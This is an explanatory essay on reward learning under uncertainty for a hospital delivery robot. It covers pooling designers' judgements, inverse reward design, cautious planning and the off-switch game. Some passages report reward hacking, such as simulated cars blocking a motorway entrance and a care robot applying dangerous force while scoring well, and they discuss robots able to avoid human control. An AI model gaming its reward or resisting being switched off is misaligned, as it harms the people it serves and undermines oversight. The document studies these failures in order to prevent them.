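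Hemming and colleagues, who mostly use equal weights, found in their reef study that performance weights narrowed the ranges with little change in calibration. However, they tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, and they warn that an improvement is not guaranteed. For a hospital with a handful of designers and few seed questions, equal weights seem the safer default, and the seed questions are still useful for checking the pool's calibration.

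### Different evidence or different wishes

All these methods assume that the experts are estimating the same thing. Experts forecasting next year's coral bleaching are, but the pharmacist and the nurse may want different things from the robot, in which case neither is making a mistake that the other could correct.

Penn describes a number that can warn an analyst before pooling, the Bhattacharyya coefficient. It runs from 0 for distributions that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones. For two bell curves with the same spread σ and centres a distance d apart, it is

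overlap = e^(−d²/(8σ²))

Medians of 5 and 80 are 2.77 apart on a logarithmic scale, so the overlap is about 0.02 when σ is 0.5. For medians of 5 and 8, it would be 0.90. An overlap as low as 0.02 suggests that pooling may hide a real disagreement, but it doesn't show what the disagreement is about.

The designers should first check that they mean the same thing by a close pass and a routine delivery. After that, the best test is to share the evidence and see whether the gap narrows. It helps to break x into parts:

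x = (chance that a close pass causes a fall) × (minutes worth accepting to prevent a fall) + (minutes worth accepting to prevent the fright)

The same two answers, 5 and 80, could have very different origins.

| | Facts differ: pharmacist | Facts differ: nurse | Values differ: pharmacist | Values differ: nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fall | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
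| Minutes to prevent a fall | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 37,500 |
| Minutes to prevent the fright | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| x at first | 5 | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| x after a log shows 1 fall in 500 passes | 8 | 11 | 5 | 80 |

The incident log closes 89% of the gap between the designers' judgements, on a logarithmic scale, if they disagreed about the facts. The remaining difference is small enough for their judgements to be pooled. The log does not narrow the gap if they disagree about how bad a fall is.

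The nurse might move towards 5 because the pharmacist outranks her, which is a good reason to collect the second answers privately. Or the gap might stay wide because she distrusts the log, knowing that staff don't report every stumble. To avoid relying on the log, the interviewer can ask both designers what x they would give if exactly 1 close pass in 500 caused a fall. If their answers still differ greatly, the disagreement is probably about values.

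Even then, talking may bring the designers closer. The pharmacist may never have thought about what a broken hip means for someone aged 85, and may want a different x once he has. He should be free to change what he wants, but the interviewer shouldn't press him to. SHELF's impartial observer doesn't help here either, because someone who had heard both designers would conclude that they want different things and would have no reason to believe in a single x.

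### Keeping both objectives, bargaining or voting

Hanea and colleagues mention that analysts sometimes give decision makers separate estimates when experts belong to different schools of thought. The robot could likewise keep two objectives, one with x near 5 and one with x near 80. This looks like the linear pool, but the 50% weights now mean that each designer has an equal say rather than an equal chance of being right.

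The difference matters as soon as the robot learns. Suppose the nurse watches two recordings and prefers a 20-minute detour to a close pass. If the robot is programmed to treat x as a single unknown, and to assume that people choose correctly 90% of the time, it will raise the weight of her distribution from 50% to 90%. A few more answers from her would reduce the weight of the pharmacist's distribution to almost zero, although she has revealed nothing about what he wants. The robot should therefore update each designer's distribution only on that designer's own choices, and change the weights of the distributions only if the hospital decides to.

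The robot still has to choose a route, and one option is to add up the two rewards. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, support such sums by citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem suggests that maximising a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. But it doesn't supply the weights, and the result depends on how the analyst scales the rewards. If both rewards deduct 1 point per minute, the average penalty for a close pass is 42.5 points, so the robot accepts detours of up to 42.5 minutes. If both instead deduct 1 point per close pass, the penalty for a minute is 0.2 points for the pharmacist and 0.0125 for the nurse. The average is about 0.106, so the robot accepts detours of only up to 9.4 minutes. A single designer who is unsure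 of x can say which of the two weights she is sure of, but with two people the choice of scale is partly a choice about whose wishes count for more, which no measurement will settle.

The designers could also bargain. Suppose avoiding a close pass takes 10 extra minutes on the ward for elderly patients and 30 on the surgical ward. If the robot takes only the shorter detour, the pharmacist loses 5 points by his own reckoning compared with no detours, and the nurse gains 70 by hers. He might agree to this in return for priority for urgent painkillers. A robot with x fixed at 20 would behave this way, so the value that made no sense as an estimate may be a good compromise. It should then go into the file as an agreement, because a learner that treats it as a belief will assign high probability to both designers wanting 20.

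A larger group could vote. If each designer has a favourite x and prefers values closer to it, the median favourite beats every other value in a majority vote. With favourites of 3, 5, 6, 40 and 80, the winner is 6. Voting discourages exaggeration, because a designer who claims to want 800 instead of 80 leaves the median at 6 but would raise a simple average from 27 to 171. But a vote takes no account of how strongly people feel, so the two designers most worried about patients would have no influence on the result. When there are several weights to set, there may be no option that beats all others.

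### Combining reward functions that conflict

Krasheninnikov and colleagues study a closely related problem, in which two sources of evidence about one person lead to conflicting reward functions. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. The standard Bayesian method multiplies the likelihoods of the two pieces of evidence, which works if both observation models are right. When the evidence conflicts this sharply, at least one model is wrong, and the product can be meaningless. For instance, multiplying the pharmacist's and the nurse's curves as if they were independent evidence about one x gives a median of 20 and a logarithmic spread of 0.35, which is even narrower than the logarithmic pool.

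They want the robot to become less certain instead. Ideally, the combined distribution would include objectives that take some weights from one source and some from the other, as well as the trade-offs in between. It would also commit the robot to whatever both sources agree on, and lead to each source's preferred behaviour about equally often. None of the seven methods they compare fully achieves this, because a distribution broad enough to allow for many kinds of error can't firmly commit the robot to what the sources agree on.

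Their main proposal, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of weights. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs in which a fraction b comes from a robot that follows the first reward function and the rest from a robot that follows the second.
3. Find the single reward function that best explains the whole set, assuming a robot that usually but not always picks the better option.
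4. Repeat with new values of b, and use the resulting collection of reward functions as the distribution.

Suppose the only alternative to a close pass is a 20-minute detour. A robot with x = 5 nearly always takes the corridor, and one with x = 80 nearly always takes the detour. If b is 0.7, about 70% of the simulated deliveries use the corridor. Keep a minute at 1 point, and assume that the imperfect robot chooses the detour with probability

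1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(x − 20)))

The value of x that makes this 30% is about 18.3. If b is 0.3, the result is 21.7.

MIRD guarantees that, judged by the true objective, no reward function in the collection leads to worse behaviour than the worse of the two original reward functions. This is reassuring if one source is roughly right about Alice. The guarantee is less useful to two designers who want different things, because the robot may still do as badly by the pharmacist's standards as if it had followed the nurse alone.

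The method also depends on where the simulated runs take place. In the example, most of the values it finds for x will be within 10 minutes of 20, because that is where the robot switches routes in this hospital. In a building where the detours take 40 minutes, a robot using most of these values would reject every detour, although the nurse would accept them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend a variant, MIRD-IF, when it is more important to include the true objective. MIRD-IF also simulates robots whose reward functions take each weight from either source.

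"Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources" compares the methods in a small simulated kitchen, with a robot that avoids closing off future options. One reward function gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. Cake and toast both start with dough, while pasta uses the flour directly. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but used up the flour for pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, in case both high scores were mistakes and pasta was the right choice. If the two sources are designers who each know what they want, making the dough is clearly better, since it helps both.

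### Learning from several teachers

Later work lets a system choose whom to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), each teacher compares two items and picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

where R is the reward and β measures how reliably that teacher picks the better item. The system knows each teacher's β in advance and uses it to decide which teacher to ask. Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also let teachers differ in expertise and in how much it costs to ask them. Their algorithms decide when to ask as well as whom, and they outperformed simpler approaches.

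This would be useful if the pharmacist and the nurse wanted the same thing and one of them were more careful or less busy. But in the first of these models the teachers share a single reward, so the system has to explain any disagreement as somebody's mistake. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether x is above 20, and believes that the pharmacist errs 10% of the time and the nurse 30%. Shown a close pass and a 20-minute detour, he picks the close pass and she picks the detour. The odds that x is below 20 become

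(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 3.9

which is a probability of 79%. The nurse may have said exactly what she wants, and the system will still treat her answer as a probable slip. An engineer can avoid this by giving each designer a separate x and estimating error rates from how often people contradict themselves on repeated questions, without counting disagreement with a colleague as an error.

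## Inferring uncertainty from the reward function the designer wrote

Interviews take time, and the hospital already has the designer's reward file, with x = 5. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, a method for estimating from such a file how unsure a robot should be about the true objective, without questioning anyone. The method depends on knowing where the designer tested her reward. If she settled on 5 while watching a robot in certain corridors, the number is good evidence about how she wants robots to behave in those corridors and much weaker evidence about anything else.

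### From the written reward back to the true one

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, judged by her true objective, in the environments where she tested it. The driving researchers described earlier worked in much this way. In symbols, the probability that she writes the proxy w̃ when her true objective is w is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β × V(w̃, w)) / Z(w)

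V(w̃, w) is the average true reward, measured by w, that a robot following w̃ collects in the test environment. Z(w) is the sum of the top line over every proxy she could have written, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how reliably she picks a good proxy. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she always picks one that produces the best available behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives

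P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w̃, w)) / Z(w)

Suppose the hospital designer could have written 1, 5, 15 or 40 for x, and tested the robot in a building where it had to choose between one close pass and an 8-minute detour. A robot with a penalty of 1 or 5 takes the corridor, and a robot with 15 or 40 takes the detour. If her true penalty is x, the corridor is worth −x points to her and the detour −8. The probability that she writes 5 is therefore

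e^(−βx) / (2e^(−βx) + 2e^(−8β))

With β = 0.2, this is 40% if the true x is 1, 32% if it is 5, 10% if it is 15 and less than 0.1% if it is 40. The file fits a true value of 1 slightly better than 5, even though she wrote 5. This is because the calculation uses only the route the robot took, and a designer whose x is 1 loses more from an unnecessary detour, so she is less likely to cause one by mistake.

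Now suppose she tested the robot only at night, in empty corridors. It never passed anyone, so it behaved the same way whatever penalty she wrote. She would have written 5 with 25% probability whatever the true x, so the posterior equals the prior. The table uses the beliefs of the unsure designer in the first section as its prior.

| Value of x | Prior | After tests in empty corridors | After tests with an 8-minute detour |
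|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 54% |
| 15 | 30% | 30% | 12% |
| 40 | 10% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Average x | 10.7 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

A robot that took the file literally would be certain of 5 in both cases. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* measures the difference in bits, as the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward. This can't exceed the length of the message the designer sends. The night tests give the robot 0 bits about x. The tests with a detour give it at most 1, because they only distinguish between two routes. The paper proves that, under its conditions, a very capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes is safe only if the goal carries impractically many bits.

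### Why the normalising term matters

Z(w) corrects for how much reward was available in the test environment. Suppose the only route in the building involves a close pass. The numerator is then 0.82 for a true x of 1 and 0.05 for a true x of 15. Without Z(w), a robot would conclude that the designer hardly minds close passes, even though she couldn't have prevented this one. Every proxy leads to the same route, so dividing by Z(w) cancels the difference.

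The normalizing constant takes the most computation, because a program has to work out how a robot would behave under every proxy the designer could have written. This is easy for four proxies, but ten weights with ten possible values each would mean ten billion planning problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One adds up only a limited sample of proxies. The other runs a robot on the written reward in the test environment, treats the resulting behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies an existing method for learning rewards from demonstrations. β is larger when the designer is assumed to be more reliable.

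### Lavaland

They tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland, based on their story of Alice and the lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In two easy versions, the robot could detect each type of terrain directly. One of these had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. In two harder versions, the robot saw only 50 numbers describing each cell and had no lava detector. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally, and they avoided it reliably in the easy versions. All the methods did much worse when a classifier sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target before the robot applied any reward, because the classifier sometimes labelled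 lava as the target.

No human designed a reward in these experiments. In the easy versions, a program drew the proxy reward at random. The robot avoided lava because, in addition to inferring a posterior over rewards, it planned for the worst reward in a sample from that posterior. Inference alone was not enough, because the training map had no lava and every weight for lava therefore fitted the proxy equally well. The sample included bad values for lava only because the prior did.

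*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar example. Every tile on a small grid has a known reward except one, whose reward has a prior with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. A robot that plans using the mean reward crosses the unknown tile, while a cautious one goes around it. The researchers chose this standard deviation themselves, and with a much narrower prior the cautious robot would presumably have crossed too.

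### Learning more from each reward

Several follow-up papers propose ways to get more evidence from designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out that a designer who can write any reward she likes reveals only which behaviour is best in her test environment. Suppose the test building has a service lift that avoids both people and delay. The robot takes the lift for every value of x, so the file again contains no information about x.

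They solved this by having the designer choose from small sets of reward functions, including ones she would never use. For example, an engineer could add a heavy penalty for taking the lift to two reward functions and set x to 5 in one and 15 in the other. One robot then takes the corridor and the other takes the 8-minute detour. The designer wants neither robot, but her choice of the less bad one shows whether her x is above 8. The algorithm searches for the set from which her choice should be most informative, updates its probabilities over reward functions by inverse reward design, and repeats.

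Mindermann and colleagues asked 20 such questions per experiment, in a flight-booking task and on a grid with 20 objects. The algorithm learned more from large sets at first, but small sets overtook a free choice among all rewards after as few as five questions. The designer was a simulation that made mistakes at exactly the rate the algorithm assumed, so real designers may well be harder to learn from. The method also can't learn a feature's weight if the feature is missing from the test environment, so it couldn't learn x in a building without people.

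In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let real people write a separate reward for each environment, then combined these rewards into one posterior. The hospital designer might write x = 5 for a ward where the detour takes 8 minutes and x = 10 for a ward where it takes 3. Although these numbers contradict each other, the behaviour each one produces in its own ward fits any x between 3 and 8.

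In the two main studies, 30 people set rewards for navigating a grid and 60 set four reward weights for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. It also reduced regret in new environments by 69.8%, where regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. The benefits were smaller over a wider range of tasks, and the two approaches did about equally well when every environment contained every feature. Participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, so the studies show that writing separate rewards helps people express a known goal, but not whether it helps someone who is unsure of her goal.

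The designer also has to decide where to test next. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has an algorithm propose the environment it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and the designer then revises her reward to suit. In a simulated driving task, the current reward tended to fail in the proposed scenes. This method worked better than choosing random scenes or the most crowded ones, both with simulated designers and with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution. With the proposed scenes, the experts wrote rewards that led to fewer collisions, departures from the road and similar violations. Some of the most useful scenes involved near misses that an automatic collision check would not have caught.

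A tool like this could help the designer who tested only at night, by proposing a busy corridor with a detour of about 10 minutes. But it would need a simulator that already contains people. He and Dragan warn that a robot may still fail in unexpected ways if the situations it encounters in use differ greatly from those available during design.

### What if the designer errs in some other way?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their model of designer error relatively simple because it treats mistakes as independent slips, and they leave systematic mistakes to later work. Designers do make systematic mistakes. The hospital designer in the earlier example may have lowered the penalty to 5 because a half-trained robot with a high penalty would not leave the pharmacy.

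The formula can handle this if the analyst knows about it. V has to describe the robot she watched. If that robot delivered nothing at 15 or 40, she would have avoided those numbers whatever her true x, and written 1 or 5 with about equal probability. The file would then contain almost no information about x, and the average would stay at 10.7. An analyst who assumes she was watching a finished robot would lower the average to 4.9.

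*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies the general case where a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. Some kinds of mistake neither help nor harm on average, while others change the inferred reward. If the hospital designer never considered a penalty above 10, an analyst who assumes she rejected 15 and 40 will be much too sure that x is low.

The pattern of a designer's errors is hard to learn from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) points out that either a person's reward or a bias in her planning can explain any particular behaviour. A file with x = 5 fits a designer who wants 5 as well as it fits one who wants 10 and habitually writes half of what she wants. Assuming a pattern also carries risk. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that small errors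 in the assumed model can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward in the worst case, though on average the errors stay small under some assumptions. That average gives little assurance to a hospital with one designer and one reward file, because the error in a single case could still be large.

Even if the model has the right form, someone has to choose β. In the example with the 8-minute detour, raising β from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the probability that x is 15 from 12% to under 2%. Mindermann and colleagues advise that β may need tuning to data from the application, because too low a value wastes evidence and too high a value can lead to overfitting.

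Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, raise the more basic objection that there may be no single true reward to infer if the designer misunderstands the robot's world. In their example, a robot can press one of two buttons, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has confused the buttons will reward pressing the wrong one and would reject any reward that made the robot press the right one. They suggest inferring which states she expects the robot to reach or avoid, then asking her about the uncertain ones.

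On five kinds of small grid, a simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations on average. The paper's method violated none, but needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simplified version left out the posterior and could not ask the designer questions. The paper's objection is also strongest when a reward attaches to actions, such as pressing a button. A designer of a hospital robot who is wrong about which corridor is busy can still write a useful penalty for close passes, because the robot will count them wherever they happen.

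### Repairing the reward instead

Some later work corrects the written reward without inferring a distribution. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) drops the assumption that the designer's reward already produces nearly the best behaviour somewhere. Its algorithm adds a correction to the written reward, learned from a person's choices between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference agent. Where the written reward already agrees with those choices, the algorithm changes it as little as possible.

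The method was tested on four simulated tasks. In one, a reward for high average speed had taught self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that other cars could not merge. In all four tasks, the repaired rewards did at least as well as every alternative tested, usually with fewer choices, although a program based on the true reward made the choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer to start from a single reward partly because people may find it hard to provide a Bayesian prior. The experts at GSK who misunderstood quartiles are evidence of that difficulty. But the repaired reward is still a single function with no range around it, so a robot can't infer from it which trade-offs are still uncertain.

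Language models that write rewards create a different difficulty, because a benchmark score can replace the designer's own choice among them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a run in which a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. The system trained an agent on each and used a benchmark score to select a reward, whose agent succeeded 89% of the time. A log of such a run lists every reward and its result, so an analyst would no longer have to guess what the alternatives were. But a high score can hide harmful behavior. In another task, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Inverse reward design applied to that reward would recover what the benchmark measures. To learn what the hospital wants, the designer would have to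 watch the trained robots and choose one herself.

### Putting an elicited prior in the empty place

Compared with an interview, inference from a reward file asks very little of the designer. She doesn't have to understand quartiles or know how sure she is, as long as someone recorded where she tested the robot. It can also cover things she never thought about. If none of the test buildings had wet floors, every weight for wet floors fits the file equally well, so the robot stays unsure about them. An interviewer would have to think of wet floors before asking about them. (The robot must still be able to sense that a wet floor is different.)

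But staying unsure means relying on the prior, and these papers say little about where it should come from. He and Dragan used a uniform prior, as did Mindermann and colleagues, who let each weight lie anywhere from −9 to 9. That is reasonable for abstract objects on a grid, but in a hospital it would make a close pass equally likely to be welcome or unwelcome.

The elicited distribution can replace P(w) in the formula. For the designer who tested only in empty corridors, all of the robot's information about x then comes from the interview.

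The file can also help the interviewer decide how to divide the interview time. Before the interview, an analyst can calculate how much the probability of the written reward changes as each weight varies. If the probability hardly changes, the tests didn't settle that weight and the interviewer should ask about it. If it changes a lot, a short check may be enough, provided the analyst trusts the model of how the designer works.

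### Counting the same judgement twice

Using both sources can count the same evidence twice, for example when a language model has already read the reward file. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats a written reward as one kind of evidence among many, alongside demonstrations, corrections and switching a robot off. It multiplies the probabilities of these pieces of evidence only if they are conditionally independent given the true reward. Under that condition, the reward file would not help someone who already knew the true x to predict the designer's other answers.

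The unsure designer's answers would probably fail that condition. She had written 5 before the interview, and the 40% probability she gave to 5 presumably reflects what she saw during testing. If an analyst uses her answers as the prior and then updates on the file, the tests with the 8-minute detour count twice. Without any new information, her average falls from 10.7 to 4.9 and the robot stops taking the detour.

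The cleanest solution is to interview the designer before she writes or tests a reward. The file then contains new evidence, unless she copies the median she gave in the interview. If she wrote the file first, the safest course is to use her interview answers for the weights they cover and the file only for the others, such as the weight for wet floors.

Dividing each of her probabilities by the likelihood, to remove the file's influence from her answers, can produce an absurd prior. In the example, it implies that she was 96% sure that x was 40 before the tests, which is almost certainly false. More likely, she learned less from watching the robot than the formula assumes, and the division magnifies that small mismatch.

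An analyst who doesn't know how far the two sources overlap can raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 ignores the file and gives an average x of 10.7, a power of one half gives 6.2, and a power of 1 treats the file as completely new information and gives 4.9. No power is obviously correct, but trying several shows which decisions depend on it. Whether the 8-minute detour is worthwhile depends on the power, while a 3-minute detour is worthwhile at every power.

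The same error can arise without an interview. In one mode of He and Dragan's method, each revised reward has to work in all the environments proposed so far, yet the update treats it as independent of the earlier rewards. Suppose the designer starts with the 8-minute detour, the algorithm then proposes three empty corridors, and she keeps x = 5 each time because it still works. The update then counts her single judgement about the detour four times. The probability that x is 15 or more falls from 40% to 12% after the first count and to 0.3% after the fourth. In their other mode, the designer writes a reward for the new environment only, which avoids most of this repeated counting, though she may still carry 5 over from one ward to the next out of habit.

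Good timing can't remove errors that the two sources share. If the designer underestimates how much a close pass frightens patients, she will probably give too low an x in the interview and write too low an x in the file. Suppose each source, taken alone, gives an estimate of the logarithm of x with a standard deviation of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their average is

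σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

The curve fitted to the designer's quartiles has a σ of 1.03. Independent errors would reduce this spread to 0.73, but with a correlation of 0.8 it should be 0.98, so the file adds almost nothing. Verdicts from recordings that show how patients react are more likely to expose a shared error than another number from the same designer.

An analyst needs a dated history to sort out these overlaps. The interview record should list the rewards the designer had already tried and the buildings where she had watched the robot, and note whether each building had people in it.

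## Acting on the distribution

The robot may have to start work before it gets more evidence about x, the number of minutes of delay worth accepting to avoid one close pass. Until then, it has only the lognormal distribution from the interview, with a median of 5 minutes and an average of 8.5. An engineer can program the robot to plan with the average, plan for a bad case, ask someone, or let someone overrule it.

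### Planning with the average

The obvious plan is the one with the highest expected reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expectation applies to each weight separately:

E[R(ξ)] = E[w₁]φ₁(ξ) + E[w₂]φ₂(ξ) + … + E[wₖ]φₖ(ξ)

Only the average weights appear in this formula. Suppose the robot can save 7 minutes by taking a corridor that involves one close pass. If each minute takes 1 point off the score and a close pass takes off x, the corridor scores 7 − x points more than the detour. With the designer's written value of 5, the robot takes the corridor and gains 2 points, but with the average of 8.5 it takes the detour, because the corridor would lose 1.5 points.

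The spread of the curve affects this decision only by raising the average. If the designer had given the same median but been more certain, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 instead of 1.03 for the logarithm of x, the average would be 5.7 and the robot would take the corridor. If her uncertainty had been symmetrical around 5, the average would be 5 however wide the spread, so the spread would not affect the route.

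### The choice of unit

Suppose a second engineer fixes the cost of a close pass at 1 point instead, so that a minute costs 1/x. The corridor now gains 7/x − 1 points. The logarithm of 1/x has the same spread as the logarithm of x, so the average of 1/x is

(1/5) × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 0.34

The expected gain is 7 × 0.34 − 1 ≈ 1.4 points, so the robot takes the corridor. The same change of unit earlier reversed the choice about the 8-minute detour.

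In general, multiplying each candidate's reward by a positive number c(x) makes the longest detour the robot accepts to avoid one close pass equal to

E[c(x) × x] / E[c(x)]

This is an average of x in which each candidate is weighted by both c(x) and its probability. Fixing the penalty for a close pass makes c(x) equal to 1/x, so high values of x count for much less. For this curve, the effect is exactly the same as leaving a minute at 1 point and lowering the designer's median from 5 to 1.7, so an engineer who picks a unit for convenience in effect changes the prior.

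The remedy already described holds fixed whatever the designer is sure of, such as the penalty for a minute of delay. This assumes that a minute of delay matters equally whatever the true x is. The choices she would make if she knew x can't confirm that assumption, because the scale of the reward wouldn't affect them. But if she wants the robot to take the 7-minute detour while she is still unsure of x, she can't be averaging on the scale that fixes a close pass at 1 point.

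The engineer could avoid asking by normalising, for example by rescaling each candidate so that the best and worst possible deliveries on a ward always differ by 1 point. This assumes that the same amount is at stake whichever candidate is right. But someone who decides that close passes are terrible will presumably think more is at stake on the ward than before. The rescaling also depends on which deliveries are possible there.

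| What the engineer holds fixed | Longest detour accepted | Route when a detour adds 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a minute | 8.5 minutes | detour |
| Best-to-worst gap, on a ward where deliveries differ by up to 30 minutes and 3 passes | 5.7 minutes | corridor |
| Best-to-worst gap, on a ward where they differ by up to 10 minutes and 10 passes | 3.8 minutes | corridor |
| Cost of a close pass | 2.9 minutes | corridor |

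With normalisation, the robot would accept a 5-minute detour on one ward and refuse it on the other, although the designer's beliefs about x are the same for both. The examples below keep a minute of delay at 1 point, which assumes she is sure how much delay matters.

### Planning for a bad case

The lava-avoiding robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead chose the trajectory that does best under whichever objective in a sample is worst for it:

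best trajectory = the ξ that maximises minᵢ Rᵢ(ξ)

The hospital robot's worst case for the corridor is the largest x in its sample. The largest of 10 draws from the designer's curve is typically about 23, the largest of 100 about 63, and the largest of 1,000 about 134. A robot that draws more samples because it has a faster computer would therefore accept longer detours, even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

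Using a percentile avoids this. The engineer could have the robot compare the routes by the reward that each has a 90% chance of reaching. The robot would then accept detours of up to 19 minutes, however many samples it drew. This figure also depends less on the choice of curve than the average does. Among the three curves that fit the designer's answers about equally well, it ranges from 17 to 20, while the average ranges from 7.2 to 10.8. But a percentile doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are, so a 5% chance that x is 1,000 would not affect the robot's route.

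Both kinds of caution depend on a reference point. Suppose the sampled values of x run from 1.3 to 19. If the engineer counts penalties from zero, the corridor scores −19 at worst and the detour always scores −7, so the robot takes the detour. If the engineer instead scores each route by how much better it is than the corridor, the corridor scores 0 under every candidate and the detour scores x − 7, which is −5.7 at worst, so the robot takes the corridor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the option scored at zero wins unless the other is better under every sampled objective. A robot that maximises the average doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the same amount from both routes' scores doesn't change the difference between them.

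They tried three reference points. Comparing with the starting state makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. Comparing with the average features of its training journeys makes it try to repeat them. The third adjusts for how much reward each objective makes available across all possible journeys. The training journeys worked best in their simulated world, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. For the hospital, journeys that the designer has watched and approved seem a sensible reference. But if she has only watched the robot squeeze past people in a busy corridor, it will treat close passes as the safe default.

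The engineer also has to decide whether to look for the worst objective once per journey or separately at every step. Suppose the sample contains one objective that deducts 1 point for each minute of delay and 15 for each close pass, and another that deducts 3 for each. A journey with 5 minutes of delay and one close pass scores −20 under the first and −18 under the second, so its worst score is −20. Choosing the worst objective at each step deducts 3 for each minute and 15 for the close pass, which gives −30 under a combination of penalties that isn't in the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still found the step-by-step version much more reliable. They suspect this was because it needed the sample to contain only one bad value for each type of terrain, rather than a single objective that was bad for all of them.

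Cautious robots also reject good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Suppose delivering a medicine is worth 30 minutes of delay and the only route to the ward has three close passes. Compared with staying in the pharmacy, the trip gains an average of 30 − 3 × 8.5 = 4.5 points. At the bad percentile it loses 27, so a robot that plans for that percentile stays in the pharmacy.

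In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong (2021) objects that taking the minimum discards what people know about trade-offs. If only one of a trillion trillion variables matters, a robot that plans for the minimum has to protect all of them, no matter what it has to give up. He argues that anyone with a good reason to expect the minimum to work better can build that reason into the objectives and average over them. He admits that he has not fully proved this, and a commenter notes that planning for the worst makes sense against an enemy who is choosing where to lay mines. The hospital has no such enemy, so if it fears that the designer's curve is too narrow, it would do better to widen the curve than to plan for the worst case under it.

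### What a question is worth

When a person is available, the robot can ask. The value of a question is

E[best expected reward after the answer] − best expected reward now

Suppose the designer can reliably say whether she prefers the corridor or the 7-minute detour. Without asking, the robot takes the detour and loses 7 points. If it asks, it loses the smaller of x and 7 points, which averages 4.7. Asking therefore saves an average of 2.3 points on this trip, and the robot should ask if the interruption is a smaller loss than that. For a 3-minute detour, asking saves only 0.4 points, because the robot is unlikely to be wrong by much, and for a 25-minute detour it saves 1.0. Asking is worth more if the answer also settles later trips.

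The spread matters here even when the average stays the same. For a designer with an average of 8.5 but a σ of only 0.25, a robot that cannot ask would choose the same route. Asking her about the 7-minute detour would be worth only 0.24 minutes, about a tenth as much. An engineer who stores only the average cannot tell which of these designers is worth asking.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) lists the conditions for this result, which include that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is often too hard to compute, so a real system could reasonably doubt that it will update this way.

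Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can also prefer not to learn, because the evidence may mislead them. Suppose the hospital robot plans for the worst x between 1 and 40, and the designer answers wrongly 10% of the time. The robot takes the detour, which limits its loss to 7. Even if she says "corridor", x might still be 40, so the robot would take the detour anyway. Because the question can't change its route, the robot won't accept any delay to ask it. An engineer therefore can't make a robot both cautious and curious just by combining worst-case planning with a rule for asking useful questions.

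### Letting someone overrule the robot

*The Off-Switch Game* applies the same calculation to a robot that can avoid human control. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Let U be what the plan is worth to that person, with being switched off worth zero. If she stops the plan exactly when U is negative, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

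min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Suppose the hospital robot proposes the corridor and a nurse can send it on the 7-minute detour instead. Then U is 7 − x and the two terms are 2.3 and 3.8, so waiting is worth 2.3 points. Asking the designer is worth the same, since the nurse is deciding the same question.

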